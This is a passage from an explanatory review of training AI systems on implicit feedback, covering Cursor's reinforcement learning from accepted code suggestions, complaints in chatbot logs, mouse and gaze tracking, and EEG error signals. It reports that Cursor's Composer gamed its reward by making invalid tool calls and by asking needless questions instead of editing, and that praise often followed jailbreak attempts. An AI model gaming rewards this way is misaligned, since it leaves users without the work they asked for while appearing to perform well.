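Here s is the state of the user's code, a is what the model does, π is the probability that it does this, and R is the reward. For each suggestion, ∇ log π is the change in the parameters that would make that suggestion more likely. Multiplying it by the reward moves the model towards suggestions that users accepted and, by a smaller step, away from those they rejected.

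The formula works only for suggestions made by the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to send the new version to users and collect new reactions. This took 1.5 to 2 hours when Jain was writing. A search engine, by contrast, can reinterpret last month's clicks using a better estimate of what people looked at.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If people used the editor equally often, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Users benefited from seeing fewer unwanted suggestions, but these figures don't show that Tab was writing more of their code.

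Acceptance is also an incomplete measure of usefulness. A model could achieve a high acceptance rate by suggesting only what the programmer was certain to type next, such as a closing bracket. Cursor's reward takes the size of a suggestion into account, which should help. A programmer may also accept a suggestion to see how it looks and then delete it. GitHub's *The road to better completions* therefore reports the company's own figures for both the acceptance rate, which rose by 12% with a new Copilot model, and the number of characters users accepted and kept, which rose by 20%.

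Rejection is harder to identify, because ignoring a suggestion requires no action. An open-source imitation of Cursor's method, RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. This rule also records a rejection when a programmer spends eleven seconds reading a long suggestion before accepting it, or stops to answer the phone.

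GitHub says it designed an automatic grader to judge the quality of suggestions from a Copilot feature that suggests the next edit. Using the grader's judgments as the reward, rather than users' reactions, let GitHub train on a large number of unlabelled code samples.

### From single suggestions to whole tasks

By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar approach for Composer, a model that does programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) from user sessions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, checks it on standard tests and releases it.

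In Cursor's A/B test, which compared two versions on different users, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor doesn't give the original rates, the number of users or any margin of error, so it is hard to tell how much these changes matter.

Cursor reports that it at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as an incorrectly written command. The model avoided a bad reward when it made an invalid request, so training made such requests more common on tasks that it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

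Composer also learned to ask unnecessary questions. Part of its reward depended on its edits, so it could avoid any penalty for bad code by asking the user for clarification instead of making a risky edit. Sometimes a question is the right response, but the reward favoured questions even when it wasn't, and the share of responses with edits fell until Cursor changed the reward. A reward of zero for making no edit works well for Tab, because a programmer who gets no suggestion simply continues typing, but it can be a mistake for Composer, whose user has asked for a change to her code and still doesn't have it.

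Jackson and colleagues expect users to give feedback less often as Composer takes on longer tasks, but more clearly, because they will be judging finished work. The feedback probably will be clearer about the work as a whole. But if someone comes back after three hours and deletes everything, that won't show which of the model's many steps was the mistake.

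## What do people give off when they use a chatbot?

Search engines can learn from clicks, but chatbot users usually have nothing to click. They read the reply and often write another message, and both how they read and what they write can show what they thought of the reply.

### Remarks made to get the task done

If a user asks a chatbot for a chart of last year's rainfall and gets a wrong one, she will probably object, because she still wants the chart. Researchers call remarks like hers naturally occurring feedback. These remarks show whether a reply was good, but people make them to get the task done, not to train the model. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) sorts them into five kinds, and Liu and colleagues use the same labels.

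| Kind | What the user might write | What it tells the collector |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "Show rainfall by month, as bars" | The request failed, and here is a clearer version |
| Correction | "No, those are millimetres, not inches" | What was wrong and how to fix it |
| Pointing out an error | "That's wrong" | Something was wrong |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure about March?" | The user has a doubt, which may be unfounded |
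| Praise | "Great, thanks" | The reply was good, or the user is polite |

Every category except praise counts as negative. Clarification is an awkward category because Don-Yehiya and colleagues use it for doubts about a reply, while Liu and colleagues use it for requests for information that the reply left out. Someone who asks for more detail may have been happy with the reply.

Researchers find these remarks in a log by giving a language model the whole conversation and a definition of each kind of remark. Don-Yehiya and colleagues instruct the model to ignore ordinary conversation, such as new questions, and to copy out and label all remaining user remarks.

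Liu and colleagues checked how well such a method works by labelling every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Two of them labelled about half of the conversations separately, to see whether they agreed. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is how often two people agree and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On whether a message contained feedback, the researchers scored 0.70, so people can recognise it fairly consistently. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, did much worse. Only 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were feedback by the researchers' labels, and it found only 36% of the feedback they had found. Newer models may do better, but a log that a model has labelled this way is missing a lot.

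That makes it hard to say how common such feedback is. Liu and colleagues studied 34 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats from people who used ChatGPT free in exchange for sharing their logs. They found feedback in 30 of the second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in over a million WildChat conversations, and counted about 45% of follow-up messages as complaints, refinements, repeated requests or praise. The two studies define feedback differently, since Jin and colleagues count a substantially reworded request as a new one. GPT-4o may also have missed some feedback, and 34 conversations is a small sample.

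Complaints become more frequent as a conversation goes on. Users who get a good answer can leave, so long conversations are disproportionately ones in which something went wrong. The increase in complaints therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the replies get worse. Users who give up also leave, and the log looks the same in both cases.

Jin and colleagues expect people to give more of this kind of feedback once they know that models learn from it, but feedback written for that reason would be explicit.

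Praise makes up only about 1% of user messages in the larger count, and it isn't always a sign that the model behaved well. In a log from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, Liu and colleagues found that many of the requests that led to praise were attempts at jailbreaking, or getting a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Users praised the model to encourage it to go further. Training a model to produce more of whatever people praised would therefore partly train it to comply with harmful requests.

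### Learning from approval in a guessing game

The simplest way to use a follow-up message is to reduce it to "good" or "bad". *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, whose method has a model reread its old conversations, tested this in a game with live players. A paid worker and a model saw the same ten tangrams, abstract shapes that might look like a bat to one person and a letter W to another. The worker knew which three to five shapes were the targets and described them in writing, and the model selected shapes. They had 20 turns to finish.

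The researchers started with an open model that could handle images and text, and trained it on 25 games between humans. After each round of about 330 games, the original version of the model classified each move as good or bad based on the worker's next remark. A remark like "try again" meant the move was bad, while describing the next target meant it was good. The researchers then trained the game-playing model on the good moves and started another round.

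Over six rounds, the share of games the model completed rose from 31% to 82%. Workers might have become better at describing shapes, so in the last round the researchers also brought back the untrained model. It completed 33% of its games, which suggests that the workers' practice explains little of the improvement. Pairs of humans completed every game. The share of single moves that were exactly right rose less, from 31% to 53%, but a worker could correct a bad move and still finish the game.

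Versions of the system that also learned from the bad moves did worse than the version that ignored them, probably because marking one move as wrong teaches a model little when it has a great many to choose from.

This is a problem for learning from ordinary chats, where complaints are far more common than praise. In the game, moving on could count as approval because there was always another target to describe. A chatbot user who changes the subject may be satisfied or may have given up. Like the participants in the sketching experiment, the game's players took part only because researchers had recruited them, at a cost of $11,180.

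### Learning from what a complaint says

A complaint like "No, those are millimetres, not inches" contains much more information than "bad". To try to use that extra information, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new replies where the old ones had drawn complaints. It was given either the original request alone or the request with the old reply and the complaint. They then trained two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to give the new replies to the original requests.

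The table shows results for models trained on WildChat conversations. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions written by people for testing, and WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
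| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped on the short questions but hurt on the long ones, where Vicuna did worse than it had with no training. Training on the Chatbot Arena log gave much the same pattern, except that complaints made no difference to Mistral on MT-Bench. Most of Mistral's large improvement came from copying a better model, whether or not anyone had complained.

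Liu and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may teach a model to guess at unspoken wishes when it should follow the request. In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Her remark is good feedback on what she wanted, but a model that learns to answer the first message with a vegan recipe will give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them.

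### Are the automated judges at fault?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue instead that complaints are useful and that automated judges, the language models researchers use to grade replies, fail to detect the improvement.

A large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, each revised the replies that had caused 1,000 real complaints, once with the complaint and once without it. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the complaint and checked whether each revision had dealt with it. Including the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

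But when Gemini 3.1 Pro had to choose the better of the two revisions without seeing the complaint, it more often chose the one made without the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked only at cases where, according to the first check, the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem and the other had not. Gemini chose the revision that had fixed the problem in only 34% of the 215 such cases for the large model and 54% of the 274 for the small one.

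The first check may favour the model that saw the complaint, because it measures whether a revision did what the user wanted, and only that model had been told what that was. So Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran a second experiment with known errors. They had a model plant mistakes in good answers to 500 difficult questions, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial step, and write the complaint that a user might make. Complaints that explained how to fix the mistake raised the large model's success from 86% to 96% and the small model's from 49% to 81%. Even a complaint like "Wrong." helped a little on average.

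This is good evidence that an accurate complaint helps a model correct a mistake. Human checkers mostly agreed with the automated check on these planted errors (kappa = 0.81). But the complaints came from the model that had planted the errors, so they were always accurate, and real users' complaints sometimes aren't.

On the real complaints, agreement between the human checker and the automated check was much weaker, with a kappa of 0.24 over 63 revisions. How bad that is depends on how often each said that a revision had fixed the problem. If both said so for half of the revisions, they agreed on about 62% of them. If both said so for 85%, they agreed on about 81%, because two raters who nearly always say yes will often agree by chance. In either case, some of the 215 and 274 cases are probably misclassified, and some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the first check.

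Random errors are unlikely to explain the whole result, though. The large model fixed the problem only with the complaint in 215 cases and, judging from the percentages, only without it in about 25. Errors equally likely for both kinds of revision wouldn't produce such a lopsided count. A systematic error could, for instance if the check credits a revision for addressing the subject of the complaint even when the revision gets the facts wrong.

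It also isn't clear that the judge chose wrongly, because a revision can fix the problem the user mentioned but be worse in other ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did find that revisions made without complaints had more changes of style and fewer of substance, which supports their view that polish biased the judge. Human comparisons of the revisions would help settle this, but the researchers found the task too difficult for people because the replies were long and covered so many subjects.

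Liu and colleagues had already tried showing the complaint to the judge, in their case a reward model. With the complaint hidden, the model scored the reply written with it above the one written from scratch only 19% of the time. Showing the complaint raised this to 48%. So hiding the complaint from a judge does make a large difference, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues would expect, but showing it only made the two kinds of reply roughly even.

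The grading also doesn't easily explain why the trained models did better on MT-Bench and worse on WildBench, since GPT-4 graded both with the same instructions. A general bias against replies improved by complaints should have lowered both scores. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues have a partial answer. They found that a model judges less accurately on problems it can't solve itself, and WildBench is harder than MT-Bench.

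The two studies also used different complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model discard any complaint that wouldn't improve the answer for other people asking the same question, such as the one about vegan pasta. Only 47.9% of complaints passed. Liu and colleagues trained on complaints without this filter, so many of theirs may have reflected one person's taste or circumstances. It could therefore be true both that a complaint usually helps to improve the reply that caused it and that about half of complaints wouldn't improve the answer for other people. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models, so they haven't shown that their filtered complaints would have improved Vicuna or Mistral.

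### Choosing which complaints to learn from

Jin and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, did train a model on filtered complaints, and their results suggest that the filtering matters a great deal. They had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite replies in light of users' follow-up messages, then trained the same model to prefer the rewrite, y⁺, to the original, y⁻. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the model π to maximise

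log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ] ).

Here x is the conversation so far, and π_ref is a copy of the model from before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the model distinguishes the two replies. The expression grows when the model makes the rewrite more likely, or the original less likely, than before training. Jin and colleagues also gave the model a short description of each user's tastes, drawn from that person's earlier chats.

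A separate reward model scored the rewrites, and any rewrite that scored below the original was discarded. With this and other quality checks, training improved the model by 23.4 points in tests on real users' requests and 17.7 points on standard benchmarks, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 points without them.

However, much of that improvement didn't come from the users. The table compares the model with a version trained on rewrites made without seeing the user's follow-up. The first column is the share of real requests on which OpenAI's o3 preferred each model's reply to ChatGPT's original, and the others are scores on two standard benchmarks.

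| Model | Preferred to ChatGPT's reply | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.5% | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Trained on rewrites made from scratch | 46.3% | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Trained on rewrites guided by users | 52.0% | 35.2 | 51.2 |

Using what users wrote added about six points on real requests and almost nothing on the benchmarks. (The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length because judges tend to favour longer replies.) An automated judge gave higher scores here when complaints were used, so judges don't always overlook them. Ten human participants also preferred the trained model's replies to the untrained model's 72.6% of the time, but they didn't compare them with replies from the version trained on rewrites made from scratch.

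The users in the log had been talking to ChatGPT, but Jin and colleagues wanted to avoid training on its output, so they had Llama write new replies to fit around the users' messages. Some complaints may therefore be about faults that the new replies don't have. For a test of mathematical and scientific reasoning, where average accuracy rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, a program wrote the user comments from a collection of solutions in which people had already marked every incorrect step.

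### Comparing a reply with hindsight

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) calculate how likely the model would have been to write its reply if it had known what the user would say next. They do this without sorting the remarks or rewriting the replies.

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and she complains that she asked for YES or NO only. The method puts her complaint into the original prompt and recalculates the probability of each token in the reply. For token y_i, the training signal is

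A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(y_i | x, earlier tokens) ],

where x is the conversation up to the reply and o is the user's next message. Suppose the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.6 to 0.9 and lowers the probability of the comma after it from 0.5 to 0.05. Then A is about 0.4 for "YES" and −2.3 for the comma. Training makes the model slightly more likely to say "YES" and much less likely to carry on afterwards. A single "bad" for the whole reply would have counted against the "YES" as well.

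If the next message is about something else, it should hardly change the probabilities, so A stays near zero and the model learns little from it. The method therefore doesn't need a separate step to find the feedback, though it does require a model that can already interpret a complaint.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations, which contained about 50,000 replies with a follow-up message. All four improved on AlpacaEval 2.0, by 0.9 to 8.2 points, and on IFEval, by 0.2 to 1.3 points. The IFEval gains are useful evidence in the dispute about judges because IFEval tests instructions that an ordinary program can check, such as a word limit. The model that gained most on AlpacaEval got slightly worse at difficult mathematics and programming questions, where its score fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

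The gains are mostly small, and comparing a model before and after training doesn't show how much of the change came from what users said. The conversations also came from a curated part of WildChat. Still, the result is some evidence that models can learn from ordinary chats despite the noise, since the researchers didn't remove vague or irrelevant messages one by one.

The method could still cause the vegan pasta mistake. A vegan recipe becomes more likely when the model is given the user's second message, so training pushes the model towards offering one before she has asked. But she may want this if the aim is to adapt the model to her.

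### How people read a reply

A user who closes the window without writing anything has still read some of the reply. Chang and colleagues tested whether her reading shows what she thought of it. Their dataset, IFLLM, covers 1,336 question-and-answer tasks by 59 Mechanical Turk workers. (The paper also gives 1,336 as the total for all 83 workers who started, before the researchers removed 24 of them for poor data, so the final number of tasks may be lower.)

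Each worker chose a topic from Wikipedia and asked chatbots about it. Two chatbots answered side by side in 695 tasks, and only one answered in the other 641. About every tenth of a second, the website recorded where the mouse was and where the worker seemed to be looking, down to the character in the reply.

People looked most at the beginning of a reply. They finished short replies quickly and reread them, while in long ones they spent more of their time near the top. These are averages, and workers differed a lot. Some read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back, and some barely read the reply.

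The mouse's position was a poor guide to where workers were looking in short replies but a good one in longer replies, because those didn't fit in their boxes and workers had to move the mouse over them to scroll.

Chang and colleagues used the recordings to measure behavior such as how long a worker spent on each reply and how far down she got. They then trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many simple decision trees, to predict which of two replies she preferred. From the text alone, the best model they tried was right about 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The replies all came from capable chatbots and seldom contained obvious errors, so there was often little in the text to separate them. With mouse and gaze measurements, accuracy rose to 64%. Workers tended to prefer the reply they had spent longer on and read further into.

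The 64% is probably somewhat too high, because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful measurements by looking at all the data, including the comparisons they later used for testing. With every measurement left in, accuracy was 61%, still better than with the text alone.

The random forest relied more on gaze for short replies and more on the mouse for long ones. Its accuracy fell from 64% to 63% without the gaze measurements, and to 61% without the mouse measurements. The drop without gaze amounts to about ten comparisons out of 695, so it may be chance. Losing so little accuracy without gaze is encouraging for anyone who wants to collect such data, because mouse movements are much easier to record.

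Reading behavior was much less informative about how good a single reply was. When Chang and colleagues used it to predict the score out of five that a worker gave, their model explained only about 5% of the variation. Workers differed in how generous they were and rarely changed their score within a session. Joachims and colleagues similarly found that clicks on search results were better evidence of how results compared than of whether any one of them was good.

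### Training on mouse movements

Chang and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with a form of DPO. GPT-4.1-mini scored the models' replies out of ten before and after training. The table shows how well each source of information predicted what workers preferred, and how much training on those predictions raised the scores.

| Source of the preferences | Correct predictions | Rise in score |
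|---|---|---|
| Text of the replies | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze, without the mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse, without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |
| The workers' own stated preferences | – | 0.11 |

Mouse movements nearly tripled the improvement, to a still modest third of a point out of ten. Adding gaze data slightly improved the predictions but made the trained models worse. Chang and colleagues suspect that the models picked up noise from the webcam data, which hurt their longer replies most.

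The last row is surprising, because the random forest was trained to predict the workers' stated preferences. Its predictions were wrong more than a third of the time, yet they seem to have been better training data than the preferences themselves. This may be partly because the random forest also produces a confidence estimate for each prediction. Chang and colleagues used a version of DPO that gives more weight to confident predictions. They couldn't weight the workers' choices this way, because those came without any measure of confidence. The comparison therefore doesn't show that mouse movements are more useful for training than ratings.

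People also rated one of the models' responses to 30 prompts. Training with both mouse and gaze data raised its average rating, but training with text alone didn't. The raters agreed only weakly with one another, and they didn't rate the version trained with mouse data alone, which had scored highest with the automated judge.

The workers had to rate or compare all the replies, so they were reading in order to judge. Someone who must choose the better of two replies has a reason to read and compare both, and her mouse movements may reflect her decision as she makes it. Someone who wants to know how long to boil an egg may read one line and leave, and a better reply lets her leave sooner. Most chatbots also show one reply at a time, and phones have no mouse. Chang and colleagues have shown that reading behaviour can reveal a preference people were about to state, but not that it does so when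 nobody has asked for one.

A predictor based on mouse movements can score a reply only after somebody has read it, so each new round of training would need new readers. An ordinary reward model can score thousands of new replies that nobody has seen.

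## What do sensing and computation cost?

In the study by Chang and colleagues, recording mouse movements took none of the workers' time, but the researchers had to build a website to capture the movements and pay for ratings to interpret them. Collecting implicit feedback therefore has two costs. The sensing cost covers recording the signal, including devices, set-up, calibration and storage. The decoding cost covers turning the recording into something a machine can learn from, which takes labelled examples, model training and computation.

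A company that runs a chatbot or a search engine pays almost nothing extra for sensing if it uses its server logs, because its servers already receive every message and click. Mouse tracking needs only a small program in the web page. Webcam gaze is harder to collect. Chang and colleagues required a calibration accuracy of at least 70%, a compromise between data quality and excluding people with poor webcams. They later flagged 39 of the 83 workers, either because too little of the gaze data fell on the replies or because the workers seemed to have viewed too little of the text. A collector pays for such sessions even if the data is unusable.

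Brain signals are the most demanding to collect. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded ten people's brain activity through 64 electrodes while they judged computer-generated images. In *Benchmarking the utility of dry-electrode electroencephalography for clinical trials*, Paillard, Bomatter and colleagues (2025) tested four headsets on 32 people and timed how long trained staff took to fit and clean each headset.

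| Channel | Device | Set-up | Calibration | Data per hour | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server logs | None beyond the servers | None | None | Under 0.1 MB | 86% at judging which complaints are of general use |
| Mouse tracking | The user's own mouse | None | None | 0.6 MB | 63% at picking the preferred reply |
| Webcam gaze | Webcam | Positioning the head | Every session | 0.6 MB | 61% at picking the preferred reply |
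| Facial video | Camera | Placing the camera | Subtracting the person's average head position | 450 MB | Better than chance at ranking three outcomes |
| Brain signals | Headset and amplifier | 11–24 minutes, plus 4–17 to clean up | Often labelled recordings from the wearer | 920 MB | 81% at telling satisfied from unsatisfied |

The data volumes are rough estimates that assume 16 bytes for each mouse or gaze record, video compressed to one megabit per second, and four bytes for each of the 64,000 measurements that Zhang and colleagues made every second. Storage should be a minor expense in every row. The set-up times are for headsets with about 20 to 30 electrodes, so a headset with 64 could take longer.

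The figures in the last column come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the channels. The 86% comes from a human check of 165 decisions by the model that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used to filter complaints. The mouse and gaze figures also draw on features of the text, such as its length. The facial result comes from the 2020 experiment by Cui and colleagues, while the other rows come from work from 2025 and 2026.

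### The brain's response to a mistake

When a person notices a mistake, the brain's electrical activity changes in a characteristic way within about half a second. Researchers call this change an error-related potential and record it with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages through electrodes on the scalp.

Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026), in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, describe the usual shape of an error-related potential. When people make a mistake in a simple choice task, the voltage over the front and middle of the scalp dips about 80 milliseconds later. A larger rise follows further back, between 200 and 500 milliseconds after the mistake. If people learn of the mistake from feedback on a screen, the dip comes 200 to 300 milliseconds after the feedback appears.

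People unintentionally produce this response to a machine's mistakes as well as their own. It is also much better timed than a facial expression, which can begin more than three seconds after the event.

Brain recordings are very noisy. Researchers see the dip and the rise clearly when they average many recordings, but a machine that learns from each reaction has to recognise the pattern in a single recording.

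Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, had people wear an electrode cap and silently watch a program play simple computer games. The program made a move every 1.5 seconds. The game sent each move to the recording software, which marked the time, so the researchers knew which stretch of brain activity followed which move. Their decoder then worked as follows:

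1. It keeps only frequencies between 0.5 and 40 cycles per second, which removes slow drift and some of the noise.
2. It cuts out 0.8 seconds of recording for each move and uses the 0.2 seconds before the move as a baseline.
3. It averages the training recordings that followed wrong moves, and separately those that followed correct ones. It then combines the electrodes in the proportions that make these two typical responses stand out most from the noise.
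4. It puts each new recording alongside the typical responses and calculates how strongly all these signals vary together. If the new recording resembles the typical error response, the numbers that link the two are large.
5. A regression model turns those numbers into a score, and the decoder reports an error if the score is above a threshold.

The third step requires somebody to know which moves in the training recordings were wrong.

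### What Xu and colleagues found

Xu and colleagues measured the decoder by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen recording of an error a higher score than a randomly chosen recording of a correct move. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect decoder gives 1. The three games were Wobble, in which a cursor moves left or right to a target; Catch, in which a cart catches a falling egg; and Maze. The table gives averages over five people.

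| Game the decoder was tested on | Trained on the same game | Trained on a different game |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.89 | 0.81 (Catch), 0.69 (Wobble) |
| Catch | 0.83 | 0.79 (Maze) |
| Wobble | 0.77 | 0.68 (Maze) |

The last column matters most to anyone who wants to use the method. If the researchers had to label every move in Maze to train the decoder, they would already know how to play Maze and wouldn't need human feedback. In Catch the right move is obvious, so they could label those recordings easily and use the resulting decoder on Maze with a modest loss in performance.

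A decoder that classifies most moves correctly can still produce mostly false alarms. Xu and colleagues' decoder recognised an average of 73% of wrong moves and 70% of correct ones across the 12 people listed in their breakdown, although the paper describes recruiting only five. At those rates, if a program made 1,000 moves and 200 were wrong, the decoder would flag 146 wrong moves and 240 correct ones, so only 38% of its alarms would be genuine. That share falls as the program improves, because fewer of its moves are wrong.

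To cope with such errors, Xu and colleagues didn't use the alarms directly. People first watched 20 complete games of Maze. The researchers then fitted a model of how good each move is, choosing its parameters so that moves without an alarm became likely and moves with an alarm became unlikely. From this model they derived an extra reward, r_a, which the learning program received on top of the game's own reward, r_g, for winning. In game number k the total was

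r_g + β(k) r_a, with β(k) = 3 exp(−k/80).

The weight β starts at 3 and drops to about 1.1 after 80 games and 0.15 after 240. Human reactions therefore guide the program early on, when it rarely wins and so gets little reward from the game. Later, false alarms have little influence.

The program learned 2.25 times as fast as it did without brain signals. It also needed reactions to an average of 506 moves per person, compared with 2,070 when people watched throughout its training. At 1.5 seconds a move, that is about 13 minutes of watching instead of 52. Participants had nothing to do except watch, so collecting the signals took up their attention for that time.

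Xu and colleagues also argue that brain signals are better than asking people to press a key. They had workers on Mechanical Turk mark each move in a maze as right or wrong. At the same pace of 1.5 seconds per move, workers who responded to at least half of the moves correctly marked 74% of correct moves and 53% of wrong ones. The decoder did clearly better on wrong moves and slightly worse on correct ones. But the workers were anonymous and online, while the people whose brain signals were recorded were volunteers in a laboratory, so some of the difference may reflect how closely each group was watching. Most of the workers also said they would want between 1.5 and 3 seconds or more per move, and a program that doesn't have to run at a fixed pace could wait for their answers.

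### Decoding since then

Decoders may no longer need labelled recordings from the person wearing them, which is the biggest practical improvement. In *ERP-XTTN*, Wyman and Hirshfield (2026) trained decoders on all but one person in a dataset, tested them on the person left out, and repeated this for each participant. They used only three electrodes and only filters that could run live.

EEGNet, a network with about 2,000 adjustable parameters, did best of their five methods on two datasets of reactions to feedback about errors, with AUCs of 0.79 and 0.86. Xu and colleagues got about the same range on the game they trained on, but the recordings are different, so the comparison is loose. EEGNet took 0.18 milliseconds to classify a recording on an ordinary computer, and the slowest of the neural networks took 2.82 milliseconds. Computation is therefore a trivial part of the resources needed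 once the decoder exists.

The datasets are a larger part of the cost. One has about 1,073 labelled recordings from each of 6 people, and the other has about 483 from each of 11. Together they contain nearly 12,000 recordings. AUC also varied between people, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. If the average is 0.86, a good many people will have a decoder that scores 0.76 or worse. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding*, a 2026 survey, calls decoding the signals of new people "a fundamental challenge".

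Robots make the problem harder. Achanccaray and colleagues found 13 studies that used error-related potentials in human-robot collaboration, all in laboratories. Average detection accuracy ranged from 54% (in a test with two people) to 87.2%. In most of the studies, researchers programmed the robot to make mistakes in 20 to 35% of trials, more often than most people would tolerate from a product.

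An error-related potential, like a scowl, depends on the person paying attention, which matters if the method is to work on someone who is busy. In one of these studies, people steered a robot arm while doing mental arithmetic, and harder arithmetic weakened their response to the robot's mistakes. In another, people guided a robot through a large virtual maze, and the response weakened in those who became bored.

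Zhang and colleagues decoded whether a person was satisfied with an image, which is closer to what a chatbot company would want. Their 81% accuracy is impressive, but they measured it under favourable conditions. Participants rated every image twice, and the researchers discarded the trials in which the two ratings disagreed, which were presumably the least clear. The decoder also used a two-second stretch of recording that ended 0.3 seconds before the participant pressed a button to rate the image. A system that replaced the button would need another way to find those two seconds.

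### Do better signals make better robots?

Decoding accuracy matters to a collector only if the decoded signals improve the machine. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting other objects. At each step, the arm received an extra reward of

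1 − p_error,

where p_error is the decoder's estimate of the chance that the person had noticed an error. Towards the end of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts. With a reward only for finishing the job and a penalty for collisions, it never succeeded. When the researchers also rewarded it for following a good path, which they had worked out in advance, it succeeded in 54%.

However, Kim and colleagues replayed existing recordings of 12 people who had watched a real robot make mistakes, so nobody in a headset watched this arm. Their result is good evidence that an arm can learn from a reward this noisy. With someone wearing the headset live, the signals would also depend on whether the wearer noticed the arm take a slight detour around a cereal box.

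The best weight to give the signals is also unsettled. Kim and colleagues got their best results with the heaviest of three weights, 0.7. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, also from 2025, reports that in a similar kind of task, the success rate rose from 22% without brain signals to 37% at a weight of 0.3, then fell to 14% at 0.5. The standard deviations were around 40 percentage points, so most of these differences could be due to chance, but a collector can't assume that giving the signals more weight will help.

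### Putting on the headset

A conventional EEG cap needs conductive gel under each electrode, and someone has to wash the gel out of the wearer's hair afterwards. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) reports that fitting one took about 30 minutes in its experiment. Dry electrodes need no gel. Paillard and colleagues compared three dry headsets with a conventional one, which was at a disadvantage on time because it had 11 more electrodes.

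| Headset | Set-up | Clean-up | Comfort, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, with gel | 23.6 min | 16.6 min | 8.2 |
| DSI-24, dry | 11.0 min | 3.6 min | 7.9 |
| Quick-20r, dry | 17.4 min | 4.2 min | 6.0 |
| zEEG, dry | 15.5 min | 3.8 min | 4.9 |

The fastest dry headset cut the total from 40 minutes to about 15. No dry headset was as comfortable as the gel cap, and comfort declined as the sessions went on, which is a drawback for a device that wearers are supposed to forget about.

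Dry electrodes are not always quicker to set up. Yamaguchi, Kurashina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative assessment of signal quality and usability of EEG and EMG recordings*, found that gel electrodes took less time to prepare, because dry ones need good contact through the hair. But gel was slowest once they counted washing and drying. A headband with embroidered electrodes took about five minutes to fit, compared with 10 to 15 for a commercial system, according to *Design and Validation of a Modular Smart Headband with Embroidered Electrodes* (2025). However, the electrodes that Wyman and Hirshfield used to detect reactions to errors sit along the midline of the head, where most people have hair.

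The other trade-off is signal quality. Paillard and colleagues found that dry electrodes gave unreliable measurements below 6 cycles per second. Part of the response to errors falls in this range, since Achanccaray and colleagues describe an increase in activity between 4 and 8 cycles per second. The dry headsets recorded an average response to unexpected sounds about as well as the gel cap did, but averaging hides a lot of noise, and feedback has to come from single reactions.

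People whose brain signals are recorded have to sit through the fitting of the EEG equipment, so it is odd to describe their feedback as effortless. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (2026) says that implicit feedback comes "without requiring additional human effort", which may be true of the reaction but leaves out the fitting.

### Somebody has to supply the labels

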